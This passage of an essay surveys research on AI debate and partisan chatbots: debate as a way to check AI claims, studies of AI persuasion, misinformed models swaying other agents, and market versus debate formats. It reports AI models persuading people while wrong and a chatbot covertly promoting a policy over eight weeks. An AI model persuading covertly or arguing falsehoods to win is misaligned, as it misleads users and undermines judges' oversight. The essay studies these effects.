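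These models had no opponent who could point out false claims and supply missing facts. Supplying missing facts matters because accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as Rand says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). But a rival trained to win would have the same reason to make many claims, and neither debater could answer 20 of them in a short reply.

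Irving and colleagues wanted judges to vote against any debater caught in a lie, however good its other arguments. A debater that makes ten claims, each 90% likely to be true, has about a 65% chance of including a false one. A debater that pads its argument therefore risks losing if the opponent finds the error and the judge recognises it.

The better debater may also win when it is wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite human debaters, including four world champions. It warns that contests of persuasion could come to depend on who has the most powerful AI. A weaker model such as Arya might lose to a leading one even when it has the facts right.

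Using the same model for both sides would not make the contest completely fair. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue better for positions that match their own beliefs. A model that leans left might therefore make a weaker case for the right than for the left.

### Whether opposing judges move closer

A debate can make the debaters agree, make a judge more accurate, or bring judges from opposite camps closer to agreement, but none of these effects guarantees the others.

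AI models that debate each other can agree on a mistake. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups of models discussed questions after one or more had received false information. A single misinformed model could persuade the others, even though a majority vote would have overruled it. On ethics questions, discussion scored 7 to 12 points lower than voting. But when most models were misinformed, discussion did better than voting.

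Political role-play can also produce agreement for reasons that have little to do with evidence. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), two models playing Republicans debated illegal immigration with no neutral participant, and one of them often adopted a neutral position. That model was only playing a part, and its change of attitude doesn't show which facts were right.

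Judges who become more accurate may still disagree with each other. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the gap in accuracy between mainstream and sceptical judges barely changed, from 2.2 points before the debates to 2.1 points afterwards. With final scores of 71.1% and 69.0%, the two groups could have agreed on anywhere from 40% to 98% of claims. If their errors were unrelated, agreement would have risen modestly, from about 53% before the debates to 58% after them.

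Debate can push judges further apart. Carro and colleagues used the system prompt to give AI judges either a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% after it read the debates with the true belief, but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% with the false belief. Still, people who let their own partisan assistants judge a debate for them might end up further apart than if they had read it themselves.

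Some conversations with AI bring people closer without setting models against each other. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Americans spent ten minutes talking to GPT-4o, which played a typical supporter of the other party. Their estimates of that party's views became more accurate by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and they felt warmer towards its supporters. Democrats, who started with larger misconceptions, gained more accuracy than Republicans. Voters' beliefs can be checked, but knowing them does not settle whether those voters are right about issues such as crime.

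Unexpected positions may help too. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that conversations reduced hostility between the parties when a chatbot from the other party agreed with the user, or one from the user's own party disagreed. So a conservative assistant that confirmed a crime figure inconvenient to conservatives might reduce hostility more than a progressive assistant that won the argument.

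### Why a market is not a debate

An ordinary conversation with one assistant is what *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) calls a consultancy. A rival company's assistant does not receive the answer, so it cannot dispute it. A user who puts the same question to two assistants gets two separate answers, neither responding to the other, and few people seem to do even that. The theorems on competing providers assume much more comparison than this.

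The experiment by He and colleagues resembled a market in the same way. Participants who used both the left-leaning and the right-leaning chatbot checked four headlines with one and four different headlines with the other, so no one saw the two chatbots disagree about the same headline.

A market could still reward accuracy if users learned which assistant to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that was either always right or always wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. Users can check a claim about a crime rate far more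 easily than one about the effects of a tariff.

Users of an ordinary assistant may also not realise that it is trying to persuade them, whereas judges in a debate know from the start that both speakers are. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive.

A partisan assistant has fewer chances to persuade people in a market than in an experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) studied 3,160 people recruited to use a chatbot that covertly promoted a universal basic income to some of them. Over eight weeks, the promotion moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation, because the subject rarely came up. But the study measured opinions about a policy. Someone who asks for a fact, such as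 last year's murder count, has already raised the subject, and one false answer is enough to mislead them.

Sellers of partisan assistants may have little interest in arranging debates between them. American cable news channels have debate programmes, but Zaman and Garimella (2025), in *Disagreement is Disappearing on U.S. Cable Debate Shows*, found that disagreement on them fell by about a third between 2017 and 2024. Fox News rarely challenged conservatives, and MSNBC rarely challenged liberals. There was least disagreement on abortion, gun rights and immigration, where viewers might have learned most from hearing the other side.

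### Formats that would make rivals answer each other

Rahman and colleagues' sessions lasted about 11 minutes per claim, far longer than most people would spend checking a murder rate. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest a shorter format, in which one assistant answers, a rival writes a single critique and the user decides. The first assistant would have to give a specific figure and link to the record it came from. A word limit would stop the critic from winning just by writing more, although Kenton and colleagues warn that a strict limit can keep the critic from explaining a real mistake clearly.

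Someone on X could already stage a rough version of such a debate by tagging both Grok and Perplexity under the same post and asking each to respond to the other. People from both parties would then see the same exchange, unlike when they each ask an assistant in private. Hiding the brand names until readers had reached a verdict might keep an assistant's political reputation from swaying their judgment.

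A company that sells a partisan assistant has little to gain from showing a competitor's objections beside its own answers. A social network, search engine or news organisation that offers several assistants would be more likely to do this. It could also ask each assistant to list the facts it accepts before the argument starts, so that users could see how much was in dispute.

Debating every question would do some harm, because it gives a false claim an advocate it might not otherwise have. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, mainstream judges changed about 13% of their initially correct answers to wrong ones after a debate. A host could avoid some of this by asking each assistant separately and starting a debate only if their answers differed. This would prevent a needless debate over a murder count that both assistants reported correctly, but nobody would challenge a mistake that both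 had made.
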